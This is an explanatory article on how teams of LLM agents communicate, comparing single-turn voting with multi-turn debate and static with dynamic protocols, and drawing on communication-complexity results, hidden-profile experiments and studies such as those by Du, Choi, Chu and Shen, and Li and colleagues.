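# Single-Turn versus Multi-Turn and Static versus Dynamic Communication in Teams of LLM Agents

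## How agent teams exchange messages and reach a decision

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it one piece at a time. An LLM agent is a running instance of a model, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has read. Researchers and software developers have often given several agents the same question, such as a school maths problem, a medical exam item or a forecast of who gains from a new policy. Even when the agents all run the same model, their answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random, so the team needs a way to turn several answers into one decision.

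The designer of an agent team makes two choices about how the agents communicate. Each agent can answer once, with a vote deciding the result, or the agents can read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The designer can also fix the rules of the exchange beforehand or let them change in response to what the agents write. Both choices affect how much the exchange costs to run, how quickly the agents agree, whether they agree on the right answer, and how far one agent's mistake spreads.

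### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is the set of rules for an exchange: who writes, who reads what, in which order, for how long, and how the final decision is made. Software engineers also use the word for something separate, the technical standards that govern how agents find one another and format their data, as in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026). A turn is one message by one agent, and a round is one pass in which every active agent writes once.

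A team's topology is the pattern of who reads whom. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes it as a directed graph, in which each agent is a point and an arrow from one agent to another means that the second sees what the first writes. Five agents who all read each other make 20 arrows. There are 8 if four of them exchange messages only with the fifth, and 4 if the five form a one-way chain. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) repeats a scheme by Guo and colleagues with four typical structures. In a layered team, each layer reads the layer before it. A centralized team routes everything through one agent, a decentralized team lets agents read each other directly, and in a shared message pool everyone writes to and reads from one common store.

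Tillmann finds three widely used methods for reaching the final decision: a majority vote, a judge (one agent with the power to decide), and consensus, where the exchange continues until no agent disagrees. Almost all systems also cap the number of rounds so that a deadlocked team does not run forever. The term "majority vote" is slightly loose, because the rule picks the most frequent answer even if it has no more than half the votes. Ties need a separate rule. In the code that Du and colleagues released for the debate procedure described below, a tie goes to the tied answer that comes first in the list, so the order of the agents decides the outcome.

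### The vote and the debate

A protocol is single-turn if each agent sends one message and does not revise it after reading the other agents' messages. The standard case is a majority vote over independent answers. One more model call, the final reader, can replace the vote by reading all the messages and writing the decision. This call counts as part of the decision rule.

A protocol is multi-turn if any agent writes after reading another's message, even if every agent writes only once. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) studies such a case, in which one agent asks for an entry in a table and the agent that holds the table sends it. The team has distributed information, meaning that each agent holds facts the others lack and the decision depends on several of those facts. In standard debate, by contrast, every agent gets the same question and facts.

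That debate procedure goes back to May 2023, when Yilun Du, Shuang Li and three colleagues posted *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. The version published at a machine-learning conference a year later (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as follows.

1. Each agent receives the question and answers it alone, giving its reasoning.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' latest answers, with an instruction to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
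3. Step 2 repeats for a chosen number of rounds. All agents in a round read the answers of the round before, so nobody gains by going last.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the majority answer wins.

In one example, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. In round 1, one agent set up the equation wrongly, tried a few values and arrived at 225, while the other found 595. In round 2, the first agent took the correct count of 140 rubies from its partner's text but got the number of emeralds wrong and answered 560. In round 3, it also reached 595.

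Suppose three agents answer the same question with 225, 595 and 225, and the correct answer is 595. A single-turn vote returns 225. In a debate, the two mistaken agents read a short, correct derivation and may switch to 595. But the agent with the right answer also reads two texts that agree on 225, and it may switch too. If all three settle on 225, the team has reached a wrong consensus. Du and colleagues observed debates that ended this way, though they found that debate generally improved the final answers.

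A debate can also produce an answer that no agent gave in round 1, which a vote over first answers cannot do. In the same study, two agents computing 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18 first answered 269 and 369. After reading each other's responses, both gave the correct answer, 275.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, put the two procedures into one formula, which makes their relation plain. Let x be the question, n the number of agents, R the number of rounds, and S(i) the set of agents whose answers agent i reads, itself included. With rounds numbered from 1:

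- **First answers:** y(i, 1) is a random draw from agent i's model, given x.
- **Revision:** y(i, r) = D(x; all y(j, r − 1) with j in S(i)), where D stands for one round of reading and rewriting.
- **Decision:** the team returns V(y(1, R), …, y(n, R)), where V picks the most frequent entry.

With R = 1, the agents take a majority vote without revising their answers. Majority voting is therefore a one-round debate, and any benefit of discussion must appear as a difference between R = 1 and some larger R.

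Papers count debate rounds differently, so their round counts aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues count the first answers as round 1, so their two-round debate contains one revision. Choi and colleagues count them as round 0, as do Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, so two rounds means two revisions and three answers from each agent.

### What the first experiments reported

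Du and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with three agents and two rounds. The comparison vote used six agents to match the six model calls that three agents make over two rounds. In an equal-budget comparison like this one, the competing protocols are allowed the same number of calls or tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, or of legal moves in the chess task.

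| Task | One agent | Vote of six | Debate, 3 agents × 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves | 29.3 | 36.0 | 45.2 |

The samples were small, about a hundred questions for most tasks, and on GSM8K and MMLU debate's lead over the vote was about as large as the standard error of either figure. Debate also led on two further samples of GSM8K, by 81 to 76 and 84 to 76, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Ten agents debating for two rounds also beat a vote of fifty agents, by 96 to 92 on arithmetic and 89 to 85 on GSM8K. On arithmetic, accuracy rose both with more agents and with more rounds, up to the four rounds tested.

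Debate also worked less well when agents saw only each other's final answers, without the reasoning. The score on MMLU dropped from 71.1 to 63.0, below the six-agent vote and roughly level with a single agent, and the score on GSM8K dropped from 85.0 to 81.6. This fits the treasure-chest example, where the useful part of the partner's message was the line that worked out the rubies. The first agent would have learned only that another agent disagreed if it had seen just the answer, 595.

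The source of these gains is disputed. In later tests, Choi and colleagues attributed most of them to the vote, and Wynn and colleagues found that some teams became less accurate during debate.

### Counting calls and text

Each agent writes once per round, so n agents make n × R model calls over R rounds. Three agents need 3 calls to answer the treasure-chest question once and 15 to debate it for five rounds.

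In the simplest single-turn vote, each agent reads only the question. In a debate where everyone reads everyone, each agent also reads n − 1 answers from the others in every later round, so adding an agent gives all the rest more to read. The text in each call also grows with the number of rounds if the program keeps earlier messages. The code by Du and colleagues keeps them all. Each call resends the agent's entire record (the question, its own earlier answers and everything it has received from the others) and adds the newest answers at the end. For the school maths problems, it also repeats the question each time.

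Suppose that the question takes 100 tokens and every answer 200, and ignore the fixed wording of the instructions. With three agents and the full history, each agent then reads:

- 100 tokens in round 1
- 800 in round 2
- 1,500 in round 3
- 2,200 in round 4
- 2,900 in round 5

Each agent reads 7,500 tokens in total and the team reads 22,500, compared with 300 for the team in the single-turn vote. The debate requires five times as many calls and produces five times as much text, but its agents read 75 times as much. If the program sends only the question and the latest round of answers, the team's total falls to 8,700.

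With Q for the length of the question and L for the length of an answer, the team's reading with full history is

n × Q × R(R + 1)/2 + n² × L × R(R − 1)/2.

The second term usually dominates, and it grows with the square of the number of agents and roughly the square of the number of rounds. Ten agents over five rounds would read 215,000 tokens, nearly ten times as many as three agents. So even when a debate uses the same number of calls as a vote, as with the six-agent vote above, the debating agents read far more text. Bills and waiting times also depend on other details, such as how a provider prices input and output tokens.

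Agents have less to read if the topology has fewer arrows, so that each agent reads only a few neighbours' messages, or if the messages are summarised. When Du and colleagues condensed the other agents' answers into a single text before passing it on, accuracy rose slightly, from 85.0 to 87.0 on GSM8K and from 71.1 to 73.0 on MMLU. However, writing the summary takes extra model calls, and the agent reading it doesn't see any facts it leaves out.

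### Static and dynamic protocols

A protocol is static if, before the first message, the designer fixes which agents take part, who reads whose messages and how many rounds there are. It is dynamic if any of these three depends on what the agents say during the run. One test is to imagine changing a message halfway through a run while keeping every random draw the same. The content of later messages may change in any multi-turn protocol, so the protocol is dynamic only if the edit could also change one of the three.

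Purely random routing is static by this test, even if the topology changes every round, because no agent's message can affect the change. For example, a program might randomly choose whose messages each agent reads before every round. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams whose members each see only part of a situation, compares random routing of messages with a gate that routes them selectively.

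A topology generated for each question is also static, although much of the literature calls it dynamic. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a generator that builds a graph to suit the task and the team. The graph is fixed before the agents start work, so it cannot change in response to their answers in round 1. In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) sort systems by whether their structure is set once before deployment, separately for each question before execution, or during execution. They call the last two dynamic. They count a pre-written branch, such as one retry after a failed search, as static. By that reasoning, a debate with a built-in rule to stop at unanimity would also be static, even though its length depends on what the agents write, so the label alone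 is a poor guide to how a system behaves.

A team can adapt its communication during a run in quite simple ways. The most common is probably a stopping rule, which determines after each round whether to hold another. Tillmann describes a system by Yin and colleagues in which an agent leaves the exchange once it has given the same answer twice. Who reads whom can also change during the run. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares three versions of a 20-round exchange. In the broadcast version, every agent reads all current answers, which is static. In the targeted version, senders choose their recipients. In the "debate" version, agents read only the answers that oppose their own, so who reads whom changes when an agent changes its answer. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trains agents to choose in every round whether to broadcast, query another agent, debate, check something with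 a tool or work alone.

The length of an exchange and its adaptability are independent of each other, so all four combinations exist:

| | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn** | Three agents answer once and a vote decides (3 calls). | Two agents answer; a third answers only if they differ (2 or 3 calls). |
| **Multi-turn** | Three agents read each other and revise for exactly five rounds, then vote (15 calls). | The same debate, but it stops as soon as all three agree (3 to 15 calls). |

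Agents in the single-turn dynamic protocol don't read each other's answers, but the program that runs the team compares the first two and brings in a third agent only if they differ. The decision is always the one a full vote of three would have given, because two matching answers out of three already make a majority.

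## When a second turn carries information that one message cannot

In a standard debate, all the agents have the same facts, so a second turn can only change how they interpret them. When agents hold different facts, one agent can send another information that the recipient could not have worked out. An agent may also not know which of its own facts matter until it reads another agent's message. This is the strongest case for multi-turn exchange, and for some problems mathematicians have proved how much a second turn reduces the communication needed.

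### Looking up one entry in a table

Suppose one agent holds a repair manual that lists, for each of K error codes, whether the machine needs service. A second agent can see which code the machine is showing. The team has to find the entry for that code. Complexity theorists call this problem INDEX.

If the manual holder sends the only message, that message must answer every possible query, which takes K bits for K yes-or-no entries. If the other agent writes first, it can name the entry it needs in log₂ K bits (rounded up) and get a one-bit reply. This reduces the total from 64 bits to 7 for 64 entries, and from 1,024 bits to 11 for 1,024 entries.

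No wording of the single message avoids this problem. There are 2^K possible manuals but only 2^(K − 1) different messages of K − 1 bits, so two different manuals must produce the same message. When the machine shows the code for an entry where the two manuals differ, the reader gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them.

Even if the team tolerates occasional errors, the message must still grow in proportion to K. Roughgarden (2015) proves this in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* and credits the result to Kremer, Nisan and Ron's *On Randomized One-round Communication Complexity* (1999). The proof runs roughly as follows.

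1. Take a manual of at least 300 entries and a message of at most K/10 bits. The sender then has at most 2^(K/10) different messages.
2. Each message fixes the reader's answer to every possible query, so it amounts to one complete list of K answers.
3. Call a list close to a manual if the two differ in fewer than a quarter of the entries. There are so few lists, and each is close to so small a share of the manuals, that more than half of all manuals have no close list at all.
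4. For those manuals, the reader is wrong on at least a quarter of the codes. Over random manuals and random codes, it therefore errs at least one time in eight.

Randomising the agents' choices doesn't help, because a randomised protocol is a mixture of fixed ones and each has this flaw. Changing the error tolerance changes the constant, but the message length stays proportional to K as long as the reader's probability of being correct must exceed one half by a fixed margin. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) gives the bound in this general form and credits Ablayev (1996) alongside Kremer and colleagues.

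The difference is large when the agents can exchange only a few bits. With seven bits for a 64-entry manual, the obvious single message lists seven entries and the reader has to guess the rest at random, which gives the right answer about 55% of the time. If the reader first asks for the entry it needs, the exchange still takes seven bits in total and always gives the right answer.

Further turns also help with some problems. In pointer chasing, two agents each hold a list of n entries, every entry names a position in the other agent's list, and the team must follow these references for k steps. For example, an invoice in one agent's files might name a contract in the other's, which names a supplier in the first agent's, and so on. If the agents alternate, k messages of log₂ n bits each are enough, or 40 bits in total for n = 1,024 and k = 4. With one message fewer, they need at least on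 the order of n/k bits, as *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) derives from earlier work. That lower bound is close to the true minimum, because Nisan and Wigderson found a method that uses one message fewer and about (n/k + k) log n bits, according to *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024).

But talking back and forth barely helps with some problems. Suppose each agent holds a subset of n items and the team must determine whether the two subsets overlap. Roughgarden notes that the amount of communication required stays proportional to n however many turns the agents take. Asking first works for the manual because one agent has a short description of exactly what it needs, but here neither agent can name the item to look for.

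### The same lookup with language models

These bounds count bits, but language models write in tokens and can omit or misread information, so Chu and Shen tested how much of the advantage remains in practice. They generated 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and drew one query for each. The main runs used two openly available models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, and every agent in a team used the same model. In the tightest condition, the messages delivered for a case could total at most 64 tokens. Senders chose which entries to pass on, and a program copied them into the message in a form like "E017=1", so no sender could misquote the manual. A final reader then estimated the probability that the machine needed service.

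| Protocol, 64 tokens, only one agent knows the query | Qwen 9B, correct of 100 | Qwen 27B, correct of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One message, a program picks the entries | 74 | 74 |
| One message, the model picks the entries | 66 | 69 |
| Query, then reply | 100 | 100 |

The program in the first row sent entries in order until the budget ran out. Seven entries fit, and the right one was among them in 29 of the 100 cases. If the reader got all of those right, it also guessed 45 of the other 71 correctly, somewhat better than chance. This was probably partly luck, but the design may also have helped. Exactly half the entries in every manual were yes, so when most of the entries in a message were yes, the unsent ones were more likely to be no. The models did worse than the program because they sent fewer entries than would fit. The 9B model sent 2.8 on average, and the 27B model, whose instructions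 suggested at most five, sent 4.9.

Query-and-reply uses more model calls than the single message, among other differences, so the comparison so far doesn't prove that the hidden query causes the gap. Chu and Shen therefore repeated the test on the same manuals and queries but let every agent see the query. Both protocols then scored 100 out of 100. A manual holder that sees the code can send the right entry without being asked, in a message of only 10 tokens.

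They put the contrast into one number using log loss, the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A reader who always answers 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, in units called nats. With L for the average loss, the measure is

D is the amount by which asking first lowers L, compared with sending one message, when the query is private, minus the same amount when the query is public.

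For the 27B model at 64 tokens, D was 0.484 nats (95% confidence interval 0.421 to 0.548), about 70% of the loss of a reader who knows nothing.

The advantage of asking first also depended on a wordy message format. With entries written as "E017=1", a whole manual takes 124 tokens for 16 entries and 460 for 64. Everything fits in a budget of 1,024 tokens, and at that budget the single message also scored 100 out of 100. Chu and Shen then packed the entries into hexadecimal digits, each standing for four yes-or-no entries. This shrinks a 64-entry manual to 16 digits, and the message with the query takes 28 to 33 tokens. On a sample of 50 manuals of the two original sizes, the 27B model answered every case correctly with this one compact message, as it did by asking first.

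This is consistent with the lower bound, because a model picks each token from many thousands of possible ones, so 64 tokens can carry far more than 64 bits. The bound starts to matter when the table is too large for the message. With 1,024 entries and 64 tokens, even the compact message delivered only part of the table, and the 27B model got 18 of 25 right, against 25 of 25 for query and reply. Agents that exchange ordinary paragraphs probably don't need a query first if the sender holds only a page of facts. An agent that holds a large archive can't send all of it, so it needs to be told what to look for.

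### Complete messages that the reader misuses

With a larger token budget, the message could include the full 1,024-entry table, which took 233 to 251 tokens. The 27B reader still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, with two confident wrong answers and one tie. When Chu and Shen gave it the same messages but raised the limit on its private reasoning from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25 correctly. The errors therefore came from too little reasoning by the reader, not from missing information in the message.

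Asking first was also right in 25 of 25 cases, since the reader had to read one entry instead of counting through a block of 256 digits. It delivered the shortest messages, at 28 tokens per case, but its three model calls together used 42,604 tokens, including the agents' private reasoning. That is about eight times the 5,095 tokens used by the reader of the complete table with the smaller reasoning limit.

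An exchange with more turns can also fail at more points. Chu and Shen ran 50 of the lookup cases on Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, and the agent that knew the code failed to pass it on in 32 of them, nearly always because it sent an empty message. Query and reply scored 35 of 50, slightly below the 37 of 50 for a single message from the program. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the query and the right entry. Qwen 9B also sometimes left out the query, mostly at the larger budgets. Its reader's probabilities rarely reflected the missing query. The reader gave 18 wrong answers in protocols with more than one turn, 17 of them with a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

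### Sending probabilities instead of facts

Agents in the lookup tests passed on facts, but many teams pass on conclusions, such as a vote or a probability. Conclusions can leave out all the relevant information even when each agent reasons perfectly. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. The order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type. Each agent therefore correctly puts the probability that they match at 50%, whichever type it has seen.

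Exchanging these answers for ten rounds would leave both agents at 50%. They could settle the question in a single turn if each instead named its connector type.

Chu and Shen measure the damage with what they call the reporting loss. Let Y be the outcome, S the information that all agents share, U all their private evidence together, and P the list of probabilities that perfectly rational agents would report, each from its own evidence. Then

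reporting loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U).

H is the conditional entropy, the lowest average log loss achievable with the information after the bar. The first term is the lowest loss achievable from the reports, and the second is the lowest achievable from the evidence itself. For the connectors, these are 0.693 nats and zero, so the reporting loss is 0.693 nats, which is all the information the evidence contained.

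The reporting loss is zero when the pieces of private evidence are independent of each other once the outcome and the shared facts are given. The team can then recover the full answer from the probabilities alone, provided it doesn't count the shared facts several times. For n agents, the rule is

log-odds of the team = sum of the agents' log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds from the shared facts alone.

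Suppose, for example, that a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. Three agents all see an inspection report that is right 75% of the time, and each also has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The report and all three sensors indicate a fault. The report alone gives odds of 3 to 1, and each agent's sensor raises that to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives 343 to 1, or 99.7%, which is too high because it counts the report three times. Dividing by 3² = 9 removes the two extra counts and gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Averaging the agents' probabilities would give only 87.5%, which is too low.

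In Chu and Shen's version of this task, both Qwen models recovered the exact team probability for all 32 combinations of readings. But in a longer version of the connector task, where capacity and temperature ratings also had to fit, the same pooling rule gave 44 correct answers out of 60 for each of the three models tested. When a program forwarded the specifications themselves, the reader got all 60 right. Nine further settings deliberately varied the reporting loss, and for Qwen 27B the measured penalty for sending probabilities stayed within 0.020 nats of the predicted loss. Qwen 9B followed the prediction less closely because it also made mistakes in estimating probabilities and reading the evidence.

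Taking turns lowered accuracy on the longer connector task. Agents that wrote one after another and read the earlier messages got 50 of 60 right with Qwen 9B and 53 with Qwen 27B, while agents that each chose their facts independently got all 60. The cause was the division of the 64 tokens, since each extra turn under a fixed budget leaves fewer tokens for the others. The first speaker received 21 tokens and a suggestion to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant ones. Every wrong answer came from a discussion that lacked a needed fact.

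Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent decision making* that votes and debates among ideally rational agents can carry no more information about the answer than the agents' combined private evidence. Discussion can therefore move evidence to where the team needs it, but can't create any. Their own method multiplies the agents' probabilities, which is exact only if the independence condition above holds and there is no prior reason to favour one answer.

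### Hidden profiles in human groups

The agent with the error code can identify the information it lacks and request it. The problem is harder when no agent detects that a fact is missing. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, but the private facts favour the right one once pooled.

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people judge a suspect. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person therefore sees two facts against the suspect and one in favour, and leans towards guilty. They would vote guilty whether or not the votes were weighted by confidence. If they shared what they knew, however, they would have three exonerating facts against two incriminating ones.

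*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) started this line of research. Groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all of its four bad ones, though the group together still had the full set. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though the instructions had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

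Discussion tended to strengthen the first impression. In one version of the experiment, support for the rival candidate B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus explain this partly by the fact that shared information is more likely to come up, because any of the four members can mention it, while only one member knows a private fact. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a shared fact has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a private one. Members also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

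The effect has held up well. Lu and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with fully shared information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*.

### Hidden profiles in teams of language models

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from studies with people, and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, generate 200 candidates for the rest. They kept the 57 candidates on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share.

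In one task, four village leaders have to choose an evacuation route. The shared facts make West City and East Town look well prepared, while a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one more thing:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

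The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which people can still reach by car, is the only safe choice. No single fact rules out either one, so an agent has little reason to think its own fact is the important one.

Li and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, ten times per task, without telling the agents that their information differed. Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents chose correctly, depending on the model. The average rose to 30.1% after discussion, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and about 98% with full information, while GPT-5 Nano did not improve with discussion. Models that reasoned better alone weren't reliably better in a group. These model families date from 2025, so the exact percentages are probably out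 of date.

People did somewhat better on three of the tasks but had the same trouble. In 24 groups of four, 12.5% of members with partial information chose correctly before a 15-minute chat and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% of people who had all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%.

Longer discussions didn't close the gap. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams scored 10.8% after 5 rounds, 20.0% after 10, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Larger groups also tended to gain less from talking, with gains of 35 percentage points for three agents, 25 for four and less than one for seven. The evidence on group size is weak, since there were only five tasks for each size above four, and six agents gained more than five did.

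To find out where the discussions failed, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on a sample of 18 tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises what has come up each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent's facts go into its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

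Once all the facts were shared, the agents nearly always combined them correctly. In ordinary discussion, though, they often settled on an option before sharing their private facts. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents fail to consider what others might know but haven't mentioned. The better models sometimes pointed out that a fact was new to them or asked for missing facts.

Telling the agents about the problem helped only somewhat. On the three tasks used for the round counts, a warning that agents had different information raised GPT-4.1's score to 36.7%, and an instruction to share everything raised it to 46.7%. The standard prompt told agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have discouraged them from listing what they knew. The size of the gains in the table is less certain than their direction, because Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% after ordinary discussion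 on the full benchmark but 17.3% on the 18 tasks, an odd gap for a sample that was mostly random.

These tasks don't strictly need a second turn. If each agent sent all its facts to a final reader, that reader would be in the same position as the single agents that scored 80.7%. Sharing everything is practical when each agent has one private sentence to add, but not when each holds thousands of documents. The team then has to find the relevant facts by asking, as with the manual.

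In each of the first two rounds of the structured exchange in the table, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts, and votes. This static schedule takes three passes, far fewer than the 15 or 20 rounds of free discussion that left GPT-4.1 below 25%. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed schedule with a controller that picks the next speaker and the next request during the discussion.

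## Why extra rounds add little when all agents have the same evidence

Agents with the same evidence can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also persuade one another to abandon correct answers. More rounds raise accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. In tests on small models, the two have often roughly cancelled out, and a vote over the agents' first answers has usually been about as accurate as a debate.

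### Vote and debate on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared the two procedures using five agents that all ran the same small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The seven tasks were arithmetic, GSM8K, the medicine and formal logic parts of MMLU, sentence completion (HellaSwag), common-sense questions, and picking the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. Each task had 100 to 300 questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for debates in which every agent read every other agent's responses.

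| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two revisions | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three revisions | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five revisions | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote had the highest average for both models, although it took only 5 calls per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the debates. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones. A sparser topology, in which each agent read only some of the others, gave similar results. Routing everything through one central agent averaged 65.5% for Qwen and 60.9% for Llama after two revisions, which was worse than using a single agent.

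For Qwen, the vote's lead came entirely from the two calculation tasks. It scored 99% on arithmetic and 94% on GSM8K, against 76% and 89% for the debate with two revisions. On the other five tasks, the debate averaged slightly higher, at 70.3% against 69.1%. Llama's vote led on those five tasks as well, by 66.1% to 64.7%. With so few questions, differences this small could easily be chance, so the results are better evidence that debate adds little than that voting is better on every kind of task.

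These results conflict with those of Du and colleagues, who found in 2023 that debate beat voting. The scoring method may explain part of the conflict. When Choi and colleagues used the 2023 study's program to extract the final answer from each GSM8K response, Qwen scored 75.3% with debate and 67.0% with voting. When they told every agent to end with its answer in a fixed format, which a program can find more reliably, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The older program had marked many correct answers as wrong, which reversed the ranking.

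### How a vote gains from independent answers

Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The vote therefore raises accuracy from 60% to about 68% without any discussion. Eleven such agents would reach 75%, and 25 would reach 85%. Voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right 32% of the time.

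When a question has many possible answers, the right answer wins a vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. Wrong answers to a sum tend to differ from one another, which probably explains why a vote among Qwen agents reached 99% on arithmetic when a single agent was right 81% of the time.

The gain disappears if the answers are copies. If four agents simply repeat what the fifth wrote, the team is right 60% of the time however many votes it counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, give a formula for the cases in between. With N agents and a correlation of ρ between any two agents' answers, the effective number of voters is

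N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Five agents with a correlation of 0.25 count as 2.5 independent voters, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.7.

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes even before they talk. A single Qwen agent scored 78.7% on the medicine questions. If it had a 78.7% chance on every question, five independent agents would have a correct majority 93% of the time, but the actual vote scored 79.4%. This is probably because the model gets some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so asking it again changes little. A vote helps on questions where the model's answers vary but the right one is the most frequent.

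### Why the expected belief stays the same

To explain their results, Choi and colleagues represent an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, so an agent with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. In the full model, the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws its answer, but the overall chances are the same. After each round, an agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself.

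Suppose five agents all start with weights of 3 to 2 and read one another's answers. On average, three of the five answers are right, which takes the weights to 6 and 4, and the belief in the right answer is still 0.6. A single debate can move that belief a long way in either direction:

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 |
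| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6. The general proof takes four steps.

1. Let a be the weight on the right answer and s the total weight, so the belief in the right answer is p = a/s.
2. The agent reads m answers. Each is right with probability p, so on average mp of them are right.
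3. The expected new belief is therefore (a + mp)/(s + m).
4. Since a = sp, this equals p(s + m)/(s + m) = p.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which can rise or fall after each bet but is expected to stay the same on average. The same four steps apply in every round, so the expected belief after any number of rounds equals the starting belief.

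Step 2 requires that the answers an agent reads are right, on average, as often as its own. This holds if all agents run the same model and everyone reads everyone, because they start with the same belief and update it on the same answers. In a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours, the agents can come to hold different beliefs. An agent can then expect to improve if its neighbours have become more accurate than it is. Even if the agents differ from the start, their pooled belief stays constant on average if everyone reads everyone and each agent's weights have the same total.

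The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the team decides by vote, and in this example revising makes the vote slightly less accurate. A vote over the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. If the agents revise once, drawing new answers from whichever belief in the table they have reached, the vote is right 66.7% of the time. The vote's accuracy falls more when the belief drops from 0.6 to 0.4 than it rises when the belief increases from 0.6 to 0.8.

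Real agents fit the model only roughly, and on some tasks they got worse with revision, although the theorem predicts no change on average. Choi and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the five agents after each revision. For Qwen, this average moved by about a point or less between the first and fifth revisions on four of the seven tasks, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The first revision also seems to have lowered accuracy on the calculation tasks. Single Qwen agents scored 81.4% on arithmetic and 87.1% on GSM8K, while the agents that had revised once averaged 54.0% and 77.4%.

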